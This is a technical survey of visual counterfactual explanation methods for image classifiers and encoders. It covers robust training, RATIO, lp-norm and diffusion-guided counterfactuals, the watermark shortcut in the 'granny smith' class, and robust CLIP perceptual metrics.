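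Freiesleben adds a less important condition, that a counterfactual must be the nearest input with a different outcome, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough. Suppose an altered loan application has a higher income and a different gender, but the higher income alone would have changed the decision. The applicant might wrongly conclude that gender mattered.

The true label separates the two concepts clearly, but it does not determine whether a particular picture explains anything. A misclassified picture can be very informative if people can see what misled the network. Browne and Swift's requirement also seems too strict, since people can recognise a pattern of pixels as an antler even though no single pixel has that meaning. A visual counterfactual needs a classifier whose decision changes when such patterns appear, and ordinary classifiers do not meet this condition.

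### What robustness contributes

If no change shorter than $r$ can flip a decision, every counterfactual must have at least length $r$, but this doesn't guarantee a visible change. CIFAR-10 networks often have an $\ell_2$ training budget of 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values, is about 2.3 brightness steps per value, which few people would notice. The optimiser makes clearly visible changes because robust networks usually stay fairly stable well beyond their training budget.

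A visible change may still be meaningless. With the salt-and-pepper weights of the earlier cat-and-dog classifier, it would only be stronger noise.

In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found that changes can be visible without being meaningful in real networks too. They computed counterfactuals for seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. One, trained with random noise, kept 71.4% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5, but its counterfactuals showed few features of the target class. Another, trained against attacks limited by a perceptual metric, kept 62.4%, and its counterfactuals had strong artefacts. The three networks with the best counterfactuals were also the most robust to this attack, with 79% to 82% accuracy. Among networks that differed only in their $\ell_2$ training budget, 0.1 seemed too small, budgets from 0.25 to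 0.75 gave similar results, and 1.0 produced some artefacts.

### RATIO: low confidence until features appear

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, compute counterfactuals directly in pixel space. For a target class $t$ and a budget $\varepsilon$ they solve

$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{z \in [0,1]^d,\; \|z - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; p_t(z),$$

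where $p_t$ is the classifier's confidence in the target class. The budget is easier to interpret than Wachter and colleagues' $\lambda$, and a viewer can watch features emerge as it grows. One can also choose the class that the network already predicts, to see what would make it more certain.

However, the optimiser keeps raising the confidence past the decision boundary for as long as the budget allows, so the result is usually not the nearest counterfactual and may contain changes that were not needed to flip the decision. Freiesleben's warning about the applicant's gender also applies here.

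The method also relies on confidence that rises only when class features appear. Adversarial training achieves this near the training pictures, but the network can still be very confident about pictures unlike any of them. Augustin and colleagues therefore train on two kinds of picture at once, in a procedure they call RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution):

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}} \Big[ \max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon_i} L(y, p(z)) \Big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}} \Big[ \max_{\|z-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon_o} L(\mathbf{1}/K, p(z)) \Big].$$

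The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second uses images from outside the classification task and trains the classifier to assign probability $1/K$ to each of the $K$ classes, even after an attack meant to raise its confidence in one of them. For CIFAR-10, these images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, and $\varepsilon_o$ is 1.0. For Restricted ImageNet, they come from the ImageNet classes it excludes.

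The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The fourth column is the network's average confidence on pictures from other datasets, which were not used in training. The last column is the probability that the network is more confident about a random test picture than about a picture from those other datasets after an attack of length 1.0 has altered it to raise the confidence.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | $\ell_2$ attack of 0.5 | Confidence on foreign pictures | Told apart under attack |
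|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 57.4% |
| Attacks on foreign pictures only | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.1% | 81.9% |
| RATIO, budget 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% | 84.3% |
| JEM | 92.8% | 40.5% | 69.7% | 14.6% |

A network became moderately robust on CIFAR-10 even when the only attacked pictures in its training came from outside that dataset. Adding such pictures to adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 raised robust accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by half a point. Augustin and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may come from having a larger training set. The comparison does not separate this effect from that of low confidence on the outside pictures.

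RATIO's counterfactuals gained pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer, and these class features became visible once the change to the image reached an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the counterfactuals looked much like those from ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 0.5. The two methods differed more when the optimiser started from an out-of-distribution image. The adversarially trained network then became highly confident before any feature of the class was visible, while RATIO's confidence rose more gradually.

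Results on SVHN house numbers are better evidence that the second term improves the images themselves. With a budget of 0.25, RATIO and adversarial training had similar robust accuracy, 64.8% and 63.0%, but RATIO produced recognisable digits where the adversarially trained network often produced distortions. Augustin and colleagues judged the images by eye, but for CIFAR-10 they avoided cherry-picking by showing a random 48 of the 70 test images that every network had misclassified.

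Augustin and colleagues also reported failures. When a car was turned into a truck, the confidence could rise from 0 to 1 with little visible change. On CIFAR-100, the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man" gave meaningless distortions, perhaps because the out-of-distribution training images included many people and training had pushed the network towards uncertainty about them. On Restricted ImageNet, the new features often formed a transparent layer over the original object, or several dog heads appeared instead of one dog. They blamed the $\ell_2$ budget, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

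### Choosing how to spend the budget

Boreiko and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind RATIO, took up this problem. They kept the optimisation problem but varied the norm,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big( \sum_i |\delta_i|^p \Big)^{1/p},$$

and compared $p = 1$, $1.5$ and $2$. The effect of $p$ is easiest to see for a single step with a fixed gradient $w$. The change that raises the target class most within the budget is

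$$\delta_i = \min\Big\{ c_i, \; \Big(\frac{|w_i|}{p\,\mu}\Big)^{1/(p-1)} \Big\} \, \mathrm{sign}(w_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the room left before the value reaches black or white, and $\mu$ sets the total to the budget. The exponent is 1 for $p = 2$ and 2 for $p = 1.5$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

In the picture with a dog in 400 corner pixels and grass in the other 9,600, the gradient might be ten times as strong at each dog pixel as at each grass pixel. With $p = 2$, each dog pixel would then change ten times as much as a grass pixel, but the grass would still receive 71% of the total change because it covers so many more pixels. With $p = 1.5$, each dog pixel would change a hundred times as much, and the grass's share would fall to 19%. With $p = 1$, the change would go to the pixels with the strongest gradient until they reached their limits, which would keep the grass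 intact but leave specks of extreme colour on the dog.

PGD has to project back into the permitted set after each step, and no efficient projection is available for the $\ell_{1.5}$ norm. Boreiko and colleagues instead adapted the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection because it never leaves that set.

1. Compute the gradient of the target class's log probability at the current picture $x^k$.
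2. Use the formula above to find the permitted picture $s^k$ that would be best if the gradient stayed the same everywhere.
3. Move part of the way towards it: $x^{k+1} = (1-\gamma^k)\, x^k + \gamma^k s^k$.

Every picture on the straight line between two permitted pictures is also permitted, so the projection is unnecessary. The fraction $\gamma^k$ shrinks over time, and the algorithm reduces it further when progress stalls. Boreiko and colleagues ran 75 steps from each of five random starting points.

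The ImageNet classifier was a publicly available ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, then briefly fine-tuned for robustness in several norms. It classified 57.5% of unaltered images correctly. The usual budgets for changing an image were 400 for $\ell_1$, 50 for $\ell_{1.5}$ and 12 for $\ell_2$. An $\ell_{1.5}$ budget of 50 can switch about 350 of an image's 150,528 values from one extreme to the other, or change all of them by 4.5 brightness steps.

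One example turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, another fluffy dog. The $\ell_1$ change stayed on the dog but raised the confidence in "Pomeranian" only to 0.33. The $\ell_2$ change raised it to 0.99 but was on average 78 pixels away from the dog. The $\ell_{1.5}$ change reached 0.94 and was on average 3 pixels away.

Eighteen machine-learning researchers, none of whom worked on visual counterfactuals, judged the results for 94 pictures. For each version, they could tick any of three properties.

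| Property | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_{1.5}$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The $\ell_{1.5}$ version did best on realism and subtlety and was level with $\ell_2$ on meaningful features. Boreiko and colleagues report that both advantages are statistically significant, but their binomial test treats all answers as independent. Each person judged many pictures, so the test somewhat overstates the evidence. Even with the best method, participants judged the pictures realistic in fewer than half of their answers, and in more than a third they found no meaningful features.

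Some of these failures occur because the budget is too small. To turn a football into a tennis ball, the optimiser would have to make black and white areas yellow, which requires a larger change than even twice the usual budget allows. The network's confidence stayed below 80% in this case, whereas successful counterfactuals typically reached 97% or more with the doubled budget. A low final confidence is therefore a useful warning that a counterfactual may have failed.

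### A bell pepper and a watermark

The most informative counterfactuals in this work are those that went wrong. One started from a photograph of a bell pepper, which the fine-tuned ResNet-50 classified correctly with a confidence of 0.95. The target class was "granny smith", a green apple, so its initial confidence was therefore at most 0.05. With an $\ell_{1.5}$ budget of 50, the optimiser raised the target confidence to 0.94, but the new picture contained shapes that looked like lettering.

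Text has nothing to do with apples, and the same kind of shape kept appearing when Boreiko and colleagues started from other pictures. They looked through the 1,300 training photographs of granny smiths and found watermarks on 90 of them, 53 from the photo agency iStockphoto. When they pasted an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark onto the original pepper picture, with no optimisation, the network classified it as a granny smith with a confidence of 0.65.

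This is good reason to believe that the network uses the lettering as evidence for the class. The idea came from the counterfactual, the training photographs provided a possible cause, and pasting in the watermark tested the idea with an ordinary edit. The network may still use the colour and shape of apples. Its confidence was lower after pasting than after optimisation, so the optimiser may well have made other changes that raised it. The altered pepper is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, because the network misclassifies it, but it is still a useful explanation.

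Boreiko and colleagues also pasted the watermark onto the test pictures and repeated the measurement with two networks that had no adversarial training. Precision is the share of pictures labelled "granny smith" that really show one.

| Network | Accuracy, all classes | Precision, "granny smith" |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% |
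| EfficientNet-B7 with extra training data | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% |

The robust network thus revealed a weakness that more accurate networks share. However, a small number of false alarms accounts for the large fall in precision. The percentages fit a test set with 30 granny smiths, in which the standard ResNet-50's false alarms rose from 3 to 22. If the other classes were about as large, those 22 came from some 30,000 pictures, so the watermark alone rarely makes the network label another object a granny smith. Most of the newly misclassified pictures must have been assigned to other classes. Boreiko and colleagues note that the lines of the watermark resemble bows, safety pins and reels.

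They found two similar cases. Changing an image of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but changing it towards "white shark" produced a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks include the bars of a diver's cage. Counterfactuals for "tench", a freshwater fish, sometimes contained fingers or faces, because anglers often hold up their catch in photographs. The evidence for both cases comes from the counterfactuals and the training photographs, without a pasting test like the one for the watermark.

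A saliency map might also have highlighted the cage, but someone would have needed a photograph of a white shark with a cage in it. The counterfactual started from an image of a reef, because the optimiser can add whatever raises the class score, including things nobody had thought to test.

### Swapping regions between photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, avoid free changes to pixels altogether. They take a second photograph that the network assigns to the target class and ask which of its regions would have to replace regions of the first photograph to change the decision. They carry out the replacement inside the network. A convolutional network first turns a picture $I$ into a grid of cells $f(I)$, each with a list of feature values, and its later layers then compute the classes from the grid. The edited grid is

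$$f(I^*) = (\mathbf{1} - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I'),$$

where $I'$ is the second photograph, $P$ rearranges its cells and $a$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 elsewhere. The aim is to change the class with as few replacements as possible.

Trying every combination of replacements would take too long, so Goyal and colleagues test each replacement on its own, keep the one that raises the target class's score most, and repeat until the decision changes. With a grid of 16 by 16 cells, the first round has 65,536 candidates. A faster version that uses gradients found the same solution in 80% of cases on a collection of bird photographs.

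For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, two seabirds, the method selected the beaks: the network would be more likely to classify the auklet as a cormorant if it had the cormorant's beak. Goyal and colleagues used such pairs to teach people to tell bird species apart, and learners did better with them than with example photographs alone.

This method explains the network actually in use, with no robust training and no loss of accuracy, and both regions come from real photographs. But it can find only what the second photograph contains. Watermarks appear on about 7% of the Granny Smith training pictures, so a randomly chosen apple photograph would usually not have revealed the problem. The edited grid may also not correspond to any possible picture.

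Using real photographs does not fully solve the problem of invisible patterns either. A cell from the cormorant's beak carries everything the network computed there, including any non-robust features. The search picks the most effective of many thousands of swaps, and the chosen cell's effect might come from an invisible texture rather than from the beak the viewer sees.

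## Visual counterfactuals for classifiers that are not robust

Most classifiers in use have had no adversarial training, partly because it lowers accuracy. Optimising the input pixels of such a classifier directly would change its decision by adding invisible noise. Swapping regions between photographs can only show features that the second photograph contains.

Other methods make counterfactuals realistic by using an image generator, a robust helper network or both alongside the classifier. These images are easier to understand, but a viewer can no longer assume that every visible change matters to the classifier.

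### Guiding a diffusion model

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses both kinds of helper. Its method, DVCE, edits a photograph with a diffusion model, which normally generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. DVCE works as follows.

1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 100 of the model's 200 noise steps. This late start preserves the layout, which a start from pure noise would discard.
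2. Have the diffusion model estimate the clean picture behind the current noisy picture $x_t$. An ordinary classifier can process this estimate, although it has never seen such noisy pictures in training.
3. Compute two gradients with respect to $x_t$: $g_c$, for the log probability of the target class, and $g_d$, for the $\ell_1$ distance between the estimate and the original photograph.
4. Shift the mean $\mu_\theta$ of the diffusion model's next, less noisy picture towards the target class and the original:

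$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta + \Sigma_t \, \|\mu_\theta\|_2 \left( 0.1 \, \frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|_2} - 0.15 \, \frac{g_d}{\|g_d\|_2} \right).$$

5. Draw the next picture from a normal distribution with this mean and the model's covariance $\Sigma_t$, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The method divides both gradients by their lengths, so the same two weights work across photographs and classifiers. Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method, needed separate tuning for each photograph. The diffusion model has no information about classes, so the features of the target class must come from the guidance.

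Guidance from an ordinary classifier was not enough to produce a visual counterfactual. When a standard Swin transformer guided the diffusion model, the classifier's confidence that a ladybird was a weevil rose to 0.99 with hardly any visible change to the image. The diffusion model had evidently left enough of the adversarial pattern in place to change the decision.

### Projecting onto a cone

Augustin and colleagues therefore brought in a robust classifier. Let $v$ be the explained classifier's gradient for the target class and $w$ the robust classifier's. The cone around $v$ contains all directions within an angle $\alpha$ of it, which they set to 30°. If $w$ lies inside the cone, they use it unchanged. Otherwise they project it onto the cone:

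$$P(w) = (u \cdot w)\, u, \qquad u = \cos\alpha \, \frac{v}{\|v\|_2} + \sin\alpha \, \frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$.

Suppose pictures have two pixels, and $v = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1.73)$, which are 60° apart. Then $w_\perp = (0, 1.73)$ and $u = (0.87, 0.5)$. Since $u \cdot w = 1.73$, the projection is $(1.5, 0.87)$, which is 30° from $v$. A step of length 0.1 in this direction raises the explained classifier's log probability by about 0.087. A step of the same length would raise it by 0.1 along $v$ and by 0.05 along $w$. If $w$ were $(0, 2)$, a step along it would have no first-order effect on the explained classifier, but the projection would still point along $(0.87, 0.5)$.

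Thus, if the two gradients are less than 120° apart, a small enough step along the projection raises the explained classifier's confidence. At larger angles, $u \cdot w$ is negative and the formula gives a direction that points away from the cone. Such angles should be rare, because unrelated gradients in a space of many thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Whenever $w$ lies outside the cone, three quarters of the guidance's squared length comes from the explained classifier and one quarter from the helper. If we ignore the rescaling by $\Sigma_t$, the helper's part is perpendicular to $v$, so to first order it doesn't affect the explained classifier's confidence. But it may still supply most of what a viewer sees. If $v$ is noise that changes independently at each step, while the helper's direction stays the same, then after 100 unit steps the explained classifier's part has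 a length of about $0.87 \times 10 = 8.7$, and the helper's part has a length of $0.5 \times 100 = 50$.

Real gradients won't match this calculation exactly, but the effect of the angle is consistent with it. With cones of 15° or less, where the helper's share of the squared length is at most 7%, the pictures often lacked features of the target class. At 30°, all the pictures that Augustin and colleagues examined had these features. They chose 30° over wider cones to stay close to the explained classifier's gradient.

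Their numerical comparison used the robust ResNet-50 from the watermark example as the classifier to be explained, so it did not test the cone. Twenty researchers rated 44 counterfactuals in a comparison of three methods. They found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of cases for DVCE, 48.4% for the pixel-space method with an $\ell_{1.5}$ budget, and 38.7% for Blended Diffusion. They judged the Blended Diffusion pictures realistic most often, in 52.2% of cases compared with 34.7% for DVCE, but some of the Blended Diffusion pictures had barely changed. For non-robust classifiers, the evidence consists of example pictures.

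### Filtering an attack

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, do without a robust network and leave the classifier's weights unchanged. Their method, ACE, runs an attack through a filter $F_\tau$, which adds noise to the picture up to level $\tau$ of a diffusion model and then removes it step by step. For a target class $y'$, ACE first solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; L\big(F_\tau(x'), y'\big) + \lambda_d \, d(x', x).$$

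The optimisation uses 50 steps of PGD with no fixed perturbation budget. The gradient passes back through the classifier and every denoising step. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, $\tau$ is 5 out of 50 noise steps, so the filter preserves most of the face.

The earlier two-pixel model shows why this can help. Its score was $x_1 + 3x_2$, and $x_2$ was zero in every realistic picture. An ideal filter resets $x_2$ to zero, so the score of the filtered picture is just $x_1$. The gradient of this score is $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1, 3)$, so the attack has to change $x_1$, the pixel that varies in real pictures. However, the resulting counterfactual hides the classifier's real and strong sensitivity to $x_2$.

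The filter can change parts of the picture unrelated to the decision, such as a person's hairstyle when the target is a smile. In a second stage, ACE marks the regions the attack changed most, fills them in again with the diffusion model, and keeps the original picture everywhere else.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on smile and age classifiers for CelebA and on traffic scenes. They noticed that a low FID can be misleading for counterfactuals because most of their pixels come unchanged from real photographs. They therefore split the photographs into two sets, edited one and compared the edited images with the other set. For smiles on CelebA, ordinary FID fell from 3.17 with DiME, an earlier diffusion method, to 1.27 with ACE, but the corrected measure fell only from 4.89 to 3.97.

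### A distance from a robust network

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, January 2026) instead uses the robust network to measure how much a picture changes on the way to the target class, while the classifier being explained determines the class. The generator $g$ is a StyleGAN, which turns a vector $z$, the latent code, into a picture.

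Equal steps in the latent code can produce very unequal changes in the picture. Zaher and colleagues therefore measure a small change $dz$ by its effect on several layers $h_k$ of a robust ResNet-50:

$$\|dz\|^2_{\text{robust}} = \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k} \, \| J_{h_k} J_g \, dz \|_2^2 ,$$

where $N_k$ is the number of activations in layer $k$. The matrix $J_g$ holds the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code, and $J_{h_k}$ those of the layer with respect to the pixels. Mathematicians call a distance carried over to the latent space in this way a pullback. A geodesic is, roughly, a path that is as short as possible under such a distance.

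In practice, they represent the path as a series of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ and minimise its energy,

$$E = \frac{T}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k} \, \big\| h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i)) \big\|_2^2 .$$

Squaring the steps favours direct paths with even spacing. If a single feature has to go from 0 to 4 in two steps, the squared steps add up to 8 with a stop at 2, 10 with a stop at 1, and 26 with a detour via 5.

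The optimisation has two phases. In the first, $z_0$ encodes the original photograph and $z_T$ a real photograph of the target class, and only the codes between them change. This gives a smooth transition between two different animals or faces. In the second phase, $z_T$ changes too, and the loss becomes $E + \lambda L(f(g(z_T)), y')$ for the explained classifier $f$, with $\lambda$ increasing over time. At regular intervals, the algorithm looks for codes on the path whose pictures $f$ assigns to the target class. The code closest to the original becomes the new endpoint, and the algorithm adds codes to the shortened path and continues.

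Zaher and colleagues tested the method on pictures of animals (AFHQ), human faces (FFHQ) and healthy or diseased leaves (PlantVillage), mainly with non-robust VGG-19 classifiers. All four baselines also search a generator's latent space. REVISE penalises pixel distance, and VSGD uses only the classification loss. RSGD adjusts each step to a pullback distance based on pixels, and RSGD-C to one based on the classifier's features. The table gives results for AFHQ; lower is better except in the last column.

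| Method | Pixel $\ell_2$ distance | Standard-feature distance | Robust-feature distance | FID | FID with a robust network | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 | 18.5 | 50.1 | 98% |
| VSGD | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 23.5 | 46.7 | 92% |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 12.9 | 37.8 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 94% |
| Perceptual geodesics | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 95% |

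The new method did best on every measure of feature distance and realism. Its lead was by far the largest on the measures that use robust networks, but those measures resemble the distance the method minimises. Zaher and colleagues computed the robust-feature distance with a robust Inception-V3 instead of the ResNet-50 to make it more independent. This reduces the overlap between the measure and what the method optimises but doesn't remove it, because robust networks may share many features.

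They say that their distance penalises brittle directions, but a change that the robust network ignores adds nothing to the energy, even if it greatly affects the explained classifier. A picture almost identical to the original could therefore satisfy both terms of the loss. The robust distance mainly raises the energy of visible detours. Avoiding an adversarial endpoint depends more on starting from a real photograph of the target class and on the limits of what the generator can produce. The baselines' results were far from the originals in robust features, so such low-energy adversarial endpoints may be rare in practice.

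### Newer methods without a robust model

Three recent methods use no robust network, but each still trains a network to produce the pictures. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues introduced the earliest, Mirror-CFE, in *Looking in the Mirror* (September 2025). They object that other methods rely on separate encoders and generators that ignore the classifier's own decision boundaries. Mirror-CFE first computes what the classifier's internal representation should become, then produces a picture.

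In the last layer, the boundary between two classes is flat. If $m$ is the target class's weight vector minus the original class's, and $b$ the difference between their constants, the method moves the representation $r$ straight through the boundary:

$$r_k = r - 2k \, \frac{m \cdot r + b}{\|m\|_2^2} \, m .$$

At $k = 0.5$ the new representation is on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ it is the mirror image of the original. With $r = (3, 1)$, $m = (-1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the representation moves to $(2, 2)$ and then to $(1, 3)$. The probability of the target class, calculated over only the target and original classes, rises from 0.12 to 0.88. A viewer can look at the pictures in order of increasing $k$ to see which changes come first.

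These representations are exact, but a decoder has to turn them into pictures. Chowdhury and colleagues train the decoder so that the classifier maps each picture back to the intended representation. A standard network can give nearly the same representation to pictures that look completely different, so a correct representation doesn't guarantee that the visible content produced it.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) makes its counterfactuals realistic by using a generator that estimates a clean picture from a noisy one in a single step. The method mixes 60% of the photograph with 40% noise, then repeatedly adjusts this mixture at the same noise level. The classifier's gradient on the clean estimate guides each adjustment. The process stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85, or after 15 updates.

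FiRe also uses the classifier's gradient to decide where the picture may change. It averages the gradient over 20 noisy copies, selects the pixels where it is strongest (5% of the picture for CelebA smiles), then keeps the largest connected patch and slightly enlarges it. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of the collection, FiRe changed 99.9% of decisions, compared with 95% for ACE. Its FID was 1.98, compared with 3.21 for ACE, and its corrected measure was 17.9, compared with 20.2. FiRe keeps edits local by design, so small edits are not evidence that the classifier uses only a small region.

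*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, October 2026) trains a network in advance to turn pictures of one class into pictures of another. The method sorts training pictures by the explained classifier's predictions and pairs each one with a similar picture from the target class. The network learns the direction from the first picture to the second, given the two class labels. An additional loss rewards changes that raise the classifier's confidence in the target class. To explain a decision, the network moves the photograph in 40 small steps, and the classifier supplies only the label at the start.

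CounterFlow changed every decision on CIFAR-10 and 99.6% on MNIST. When Sevellec and colleagues left out the classifier loss, 68.9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures still reached the target class. The classifier had sorted the training pictures, but it was 94.8% accurate, so its labels were close to the true ones. Much of what CounterFlow shows may therefore be the general difference between two classes of picture. The classifier's decision also tended to change early in the sequence, so most of the later visible changes were not needed to change it.

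### Which changes matter to the classifier?

A generator used to produce counterfactuals can add features that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a smile classifier responds only to visible teeth. Teeth often appear together with raised cheeks and narrowed eyes, so the generator may change all of these at once. The classifier's confidence rises because of the teeth, but a viewer may conclude that it also uses the eyes.

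The most common check is whether the explained classifier changes its decision. This rules out edits that have no effect, but it doesn't show which part of an edit changed the decision, or even that the edit depends on this particular classifier. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, made counterfactuals for medical images without using any classifier. They trained a network to separate the features two sets of images share from those that distinguish them, then exchanged the distinguishing features. A classifier trained separately on real images assigned the edited images to the intended class in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. So a generator that has learned the difference between two classes can change the decision of a classifier it has never been connected to.

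Another check is to leave out the robust classifier. When Augustin and colleagues did this, the visible changes largely disappeared, so the changes depended on that classifier. But the experiment cannot determine whether the robust classifier added features of its own or brought out features that both classifiers share and that noise had hidden in the explained classifier's gradient.

For two photographs, they also combined each of three non-robust classifiers with each of three robust ones. Changing the robust classifier made about as little difference as changing the random noise, so the pictures probably don't reflect the quirks of a single robust classifier. But all three robust classifiers were trained on ImageNet, so they could add the same irrelevant features.

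It is more informative to keep the helper and change the explained classifier. The robust ResNet-50's own counterfactuals for "granny smith" contained lettering, but the lettering disappeared when the same network helped to explain two non-robust networks, a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt. The explained classifier must therefore have some influence on the picture. These two networks may still be affected by watermarks, since pasting the watermark into photographs had reduced the accuracy of other non-robust networks, including one trained on extra data.

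With the target class "bee", DVCE added flowers but no bee, and with "tiger cat" it added the face of a tiger. This happened because many training photographs of bees consist mostly of flowers, and the "tiger cat" class contains tigers by mistake. The helper was also trained on these photographs, so the generated images alone do not establish that the non-robust classifiers use the same cues.

Blurring can test whether invisible noise changed the classifier's decision. Chowdhury and colleagues blurred each counterfactual and counted how many the classifier still assigned to the target class. On MNIST, the share was 99% for Mirror-CFE and 79% for the best competing method. On images of clothing and blood cells, it was also 99% for the first Mirror-CFE images past the decision boundary, even though the researchers judged several of these to be adversarial. Ordinary PGD noise on the blood cells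 passed the test just as often. Some adversarial patterns evidently survive blurring. The test also cannot detect visible features that the classifier ignores.

A more direct test is to undo parts of the edit. In the smile example, one would restore the original eyes and measure the confidence again, then do the same with the teeth. Pasting the watermark into an unedited photograph was the reverse of this test. Undoing one change at a time can still mislead. If the teeth and the raised cheeks are each enough for the classifier to predict a smile, restoring only one leaves the decision unchanged, so neither seems to matter until both are restored.

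## Explaining why an embedding judges two images similar

A classifier assigns an image to a named class, so one can look for changes to the image that would raise that class's score. But an image encoder such as DINO returns only a vector. If the vectors for two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.9, one can't tell from that number whether the photographs share an animal, a background, a colour scheme or a logo in the corner.

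Robust encoders help with part of this problem because inverting their embeddings, like inverting robust classifiers, gives readable pictures. Each picture shows what the embedding retains from one photograph. Researchers use other methods to find which shared property raised a pair's similarity score, and these methods also work on ordinary encoders.

### From cosine similarity to a perceptual metric

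In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) turn the cosine similarity of two embeddings $\phi(x_1)$ and $\phi(x_2)$ into a distance:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \sqrt{1 - \cos\big(\phi(x_1), \phi(x_2)\big)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \left\| \frac{\phi(x_1)}{\|\phi(x_1)\|_2} - \frac{\phi(x_2)}{\|\phi(x_2)\|_2} \right\|_2 .$$

The distance between two images is the square root of one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so a similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.32. Without the square root, the distance between two embeddings could be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. For example, if three embeddings point at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance between the first and last would be 1, but their distances to the middle one would be 0.29 each, or 0.59 in total before rounding. With the root, those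 two distances are 0.54 each and add up to more than the direct distance, which is still 1. Two different images have a distance of zero if their embeddings point in the same direction, and feature inversion searches for such images.

Researchers use a forced-choice test to check whether a similarity metric agrees with human perception. People see a reference image and two others, and choose which of the two is more similar to the reference. The metric's accuracy is the share of cases in which people choose the image with the higher cosine similarity to the reference. Random guessing would give 50%. The test uses only the order of the two similarities, so even perfect accuracy would not establish what a cosine similarity of 0.9 means on its own.

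Two common datasets of human similarity judgements are BAPPS and NIGHTS. BAPPS contains 64 by 64 pixel patches of real images with distortions such as blur or colour changes. NIGHTS contains larger synthetic images that differ in pose, perspective, foreground colour, object shape or the number of items. The LPIPS metric was tuned on BAPPS, and a newer metric, DreamSim, was tuned on NIGHTS.

### Two ways to make CLIP robust

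Croce and colleagues started from existing CLIP models and trained the image encoder further on attacked ImageNet pictures. They compared two training objectives from earlier work. The first, TeCoA, uses class labels. CLIP's text encoder $\psi$ turns each class name into a prompt embedding $\psi(t_k)$, for a text such as "A photo of a dog", and the similarity $f_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$ serves as the logit for class $k$. The rest is ordinary adversarial training with the loss

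$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x+\delta)}} .$$

The second, FARE, uses no labels or texts. It keeps a frozen copy $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ of the original encoder and trains the new one to return the original embedding of the clean picture even when the picture is under attack:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big\| \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \big\|_2^2 .$$

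Since FARE needs only an image encoder, Croce and colleagues could also apply it to DINO, which has no text encoder. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of training to the encoders of models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change.

The TeCoA and FARE losses let an encoder discard different information. Two photographs of dogs in different poses could receive the same embedding without raising the TeCoA loss, as long as that embedding is close to that of the "dog" prompt. Under FARE, giving them the same embedding would raise the loss unless the original encoder already did so.

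FARE is therefore the better choice for learning about the original model. If the new encoder reproduces the original's embeddings of clean photographs, it also reproduces their similarities. If each embedding, scaled to length one, moves by at most 0.05, the cosine similarity of a pair changes by at most 0.1, so an original score of 0.9 stays above 0.8.

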